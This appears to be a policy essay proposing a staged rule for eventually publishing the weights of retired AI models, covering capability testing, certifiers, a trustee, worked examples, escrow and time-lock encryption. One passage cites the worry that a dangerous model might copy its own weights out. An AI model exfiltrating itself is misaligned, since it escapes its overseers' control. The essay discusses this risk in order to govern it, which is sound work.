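1. On the day it retires a model, the developer names the exact version, lists its reasons for closure, and states what evidence would end each one and who will certify it.
2. Within six months, the developer gives approved researchers supervised access to the weights on its own machines. It publishes the criteria for approval.
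3. Independent testers compare the model's dangerous skills with those of named open-weight models, after removing the safeguards from both. The model passes if it does not exceed the open models in any dangerous skill by more than an agreed margin.
4. The named certifiers clear each of the other reasons separately. The developer may revive a cleared reason only if it has new evidence.
5. Once the certifiers have cleared every reason, the developer publishes the weights within 90 days.
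6. If the model is still closed five years after retirement, the developer publishes a justification for each remaining reason and does so again every five years. If it misses a deadline, an outside trustee takes over the decision.

Research access comes first because the developer can stop it if something goes wrong, and because researchers may find dangers that the testers missed. OpenAI used a similar order with GPT-2, sharing the model with partners whose findings could have changed the release plan.

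The named open-weight models serve as a fixed reference point, and the testers may change the list only after publishing a review.

If *t*₁ to *t*₅ are the dates on which the certifiers clear the five reasons, including dangerous skills, the earliest opening date is

max(*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₄, *t*₅)

The model stays closed as long as any one reason still applies. If each reason independently has an 80% chance of ending within five years, the chance that all five will have ended is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Most models would then still be closed on the backstop date, so the quality of the published justification matters a great deal, and a developer should not list a reason just to be safe.

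*Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes that developers open models only in tiers, as they demonstrate safety. This places the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, which is sensible when a model is new. The combined rule keeps that requirement for the first five years. After that, the developer must also argue for keeping the model closed, much as the French Senate's culture committee wanted for old defence papers.

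Automatic release on the backstop date would be simpler, but nobody could undo it if the date proved too early. Without the trustee, a developer could keep a model closed by doing nothing. The trustee could order new tests, extend the closure or approve publication.

### Two models under the rule

Suppose a company retires two models in January 2027. One is a general assistant with no unusual skills. The other can plan and carry out long attacks on computer networks, and the company has let only vetted customers use that skill. Similarly, users of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 need verification for specialised cybersecurity and biomedical work, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

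All the dates below are invented:

| | General assistant | Model with severe cyber skills |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised research begins | July 2027 | July 2027, for a few vetted groups |
| Dangerous skills | Cleared in November 2027 | Not cleared by 2032 |
| Personal data | Cleared in 2028 | Cleared in 2028 |
| Trade secrets | Cleared in 2029 | Cleared in 2030 |
| Attacks that carry over | Cleared in June 2029 | Cleared in 2030 |
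| The model's own interests | Cleared in 2028 | Cleared in 2028 |
| Backstop date, January 2032 | Already open | Justification due |
| Opening | By September 2029 | Unknown |

The assistant passes the test of dangerous skills within a year, but its weights stay closed for almost two more years, until the last current model that shares its weaknesses is retired. Rivals match its abilities long before then. Researchers can use the assistant in the meantime.

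The cyber model is a harder case. In 2029 an open-weight model equals it on short tasks but fails to complete a long simulated attack, as GLM-5.2 did when compared with Claude Opus 4.6. The testers included both kinds of task in the agreed test, so they don't clear the archived model for release. In 2031 a newer open-weight model completes the whole attack. The archived model still isn't released automatically, because the newer model isn't on the named list. The testers must first publish a review, and they might reasonably keep the old list if hospitals and water companies are still repairing their systems.

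The developer therefore must justify continued closure in January 2032. It can publish the scores and the margin by which the model failed, but it should leave out details of the attacks. It must justify closure again in 2037 unless the testers have cleared the model by then.

By that stage the developer should also have to explain why it still keeps the weights. Haggstrom imagines a company that finds extremely dangerous abilities in a model it has already deployed. He thinks keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless, because someone might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out. If such a case is plausible, he argues, Anthropic should not have promised to preserve every model.

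A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested storing a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, letting safety researchers study it there for some time, and perhaps setting a date for permanent deletion. The rule could allow deletion as a third choice on the backstop date. Deletion is as irreversible as publication and would also destroy evidence of how the model became dangerous, so the developer should need the trustee's agreement.

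### Objections to the rule

All this testing would cost a lot. Anthropic lists 19 model versions as retired between November 2024 and August 2026. If a company retires ten versions a year, and each stays closed for five years with annual tests, testers will eventually have to examine 50 models a year. They could reduce the work by testing only the most capable model of each generation, and by repeating a test only when a stronger open-weight model appears. Even then, a company might reasonably offer hosted access to most old models and reserve the full procedure for the few whose weights researchers want.

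The certifiers may also have interests of their own. A tester paid by the developer may avoid a finding that would lose it the next contract. A company that assesses its own model could clear it too readily if it expects good publicity from openness, and may never publish the assessment. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A government institute is more independent of the company, but its government may want to use a model that can break into computers and so prefer to keep it from others. Using two testers with different interests, and publishing their disagreements, would help with most of these problems. An auditor would still depend on the developer's cooperation, because only the developer fully understands its trade secrets.

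A harder objection is that the developer could renew the closure forever. US agencies met the legal test for the Kennedy records partly by repeating its words, and a company could similarly reprint the same justification every five years. The rule could require new test results for each renewal and the trustee's consent from the second renewal onwards. A firm limit on renewals would have the same drawback as for the Zoé plans, but without one, some models may never open. The public would at least know which reason for closure remained and what evidence supported it.

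Finally, the developer may not exist by the backstop date. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights does not guarantee their survival once the company is gone. A buyer could delete them to save trouble, or creditors could sell them. A change of owner raises similar doubts. IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, the month when the six months for Grok 3 ran out. There is no evidence that the takeover caused the delay, but a contract with an outside trustee could bind a new owner, while a post on social media is unlikely to.

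### Escrow and time locks

In escrow, the developer gives a third party a copy of the weights and written instructions for releasing them. Software customers sometimes use escrow to make sure they get a program's source code if the supplier fails. The escrow holder should run the model before sealing the copy and compare its answers with records of the original, because the developer could otherwise deposit the wrong file.

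A second copy gives thieves another target, so the developer should encrypt it and divide the key. One method splits the key among five institutions so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. A thief would need the encrypted file and the shares of three institutions. If two institutions closed, the other three could still open the model. But three institutions could also agree to open it early, so the developer should choose institutions that are in different countries and have little reason to collude.

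Time-locked encryption replaces most of that trust with a long calculation. The person who locks the file picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N*. The key to the file depends on

2^(2^*k*) mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Anyone can find this number by starting with 2 and squaring it *k* times, keeping only the remainder at each step. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The person who knows *p* and *q* can take a shortcut, by first reducing 2^*k* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and can therefore lock the file in moments.

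A ten-year lock needs about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ squarings for a machine that does a million a second. The opening date depends on when someone runs the calculation and how fast their machine is. A machine ten times faster would open the file after one year, and if nobody runs the calculation, the file stays closed. A group of independent servers can time the release more accurately by jointly publishing a new key on each set date, but this again depends on enough of them surviving and not colluding.

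Both methods suit a developer that wants to prevent itself from postponing a date. They suit the combined rule poorly, because once the locked file is public, nobody can renew the closure. A time lock that opened in 2032 would have released the cyber model even though the testers had never cleared it. Locking the developer's confidential reasons for closure would be safer, and would let historians later check whether those reasons were honest.

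Neither method can detect an event. No calculation on the weights will reveal that a company has gone bankrupt or that an open-weight model has completed a simulated attack. Somebody has to observe the event and sign a statement. Software can check that the signature is genuine but not that the statement is true.

Requiring two of three reporters to agree reduces the risk. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly certifying the event, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two do so is about 2.8%. But all three would probably rely on the same few test results, so the risk would be higher than that.
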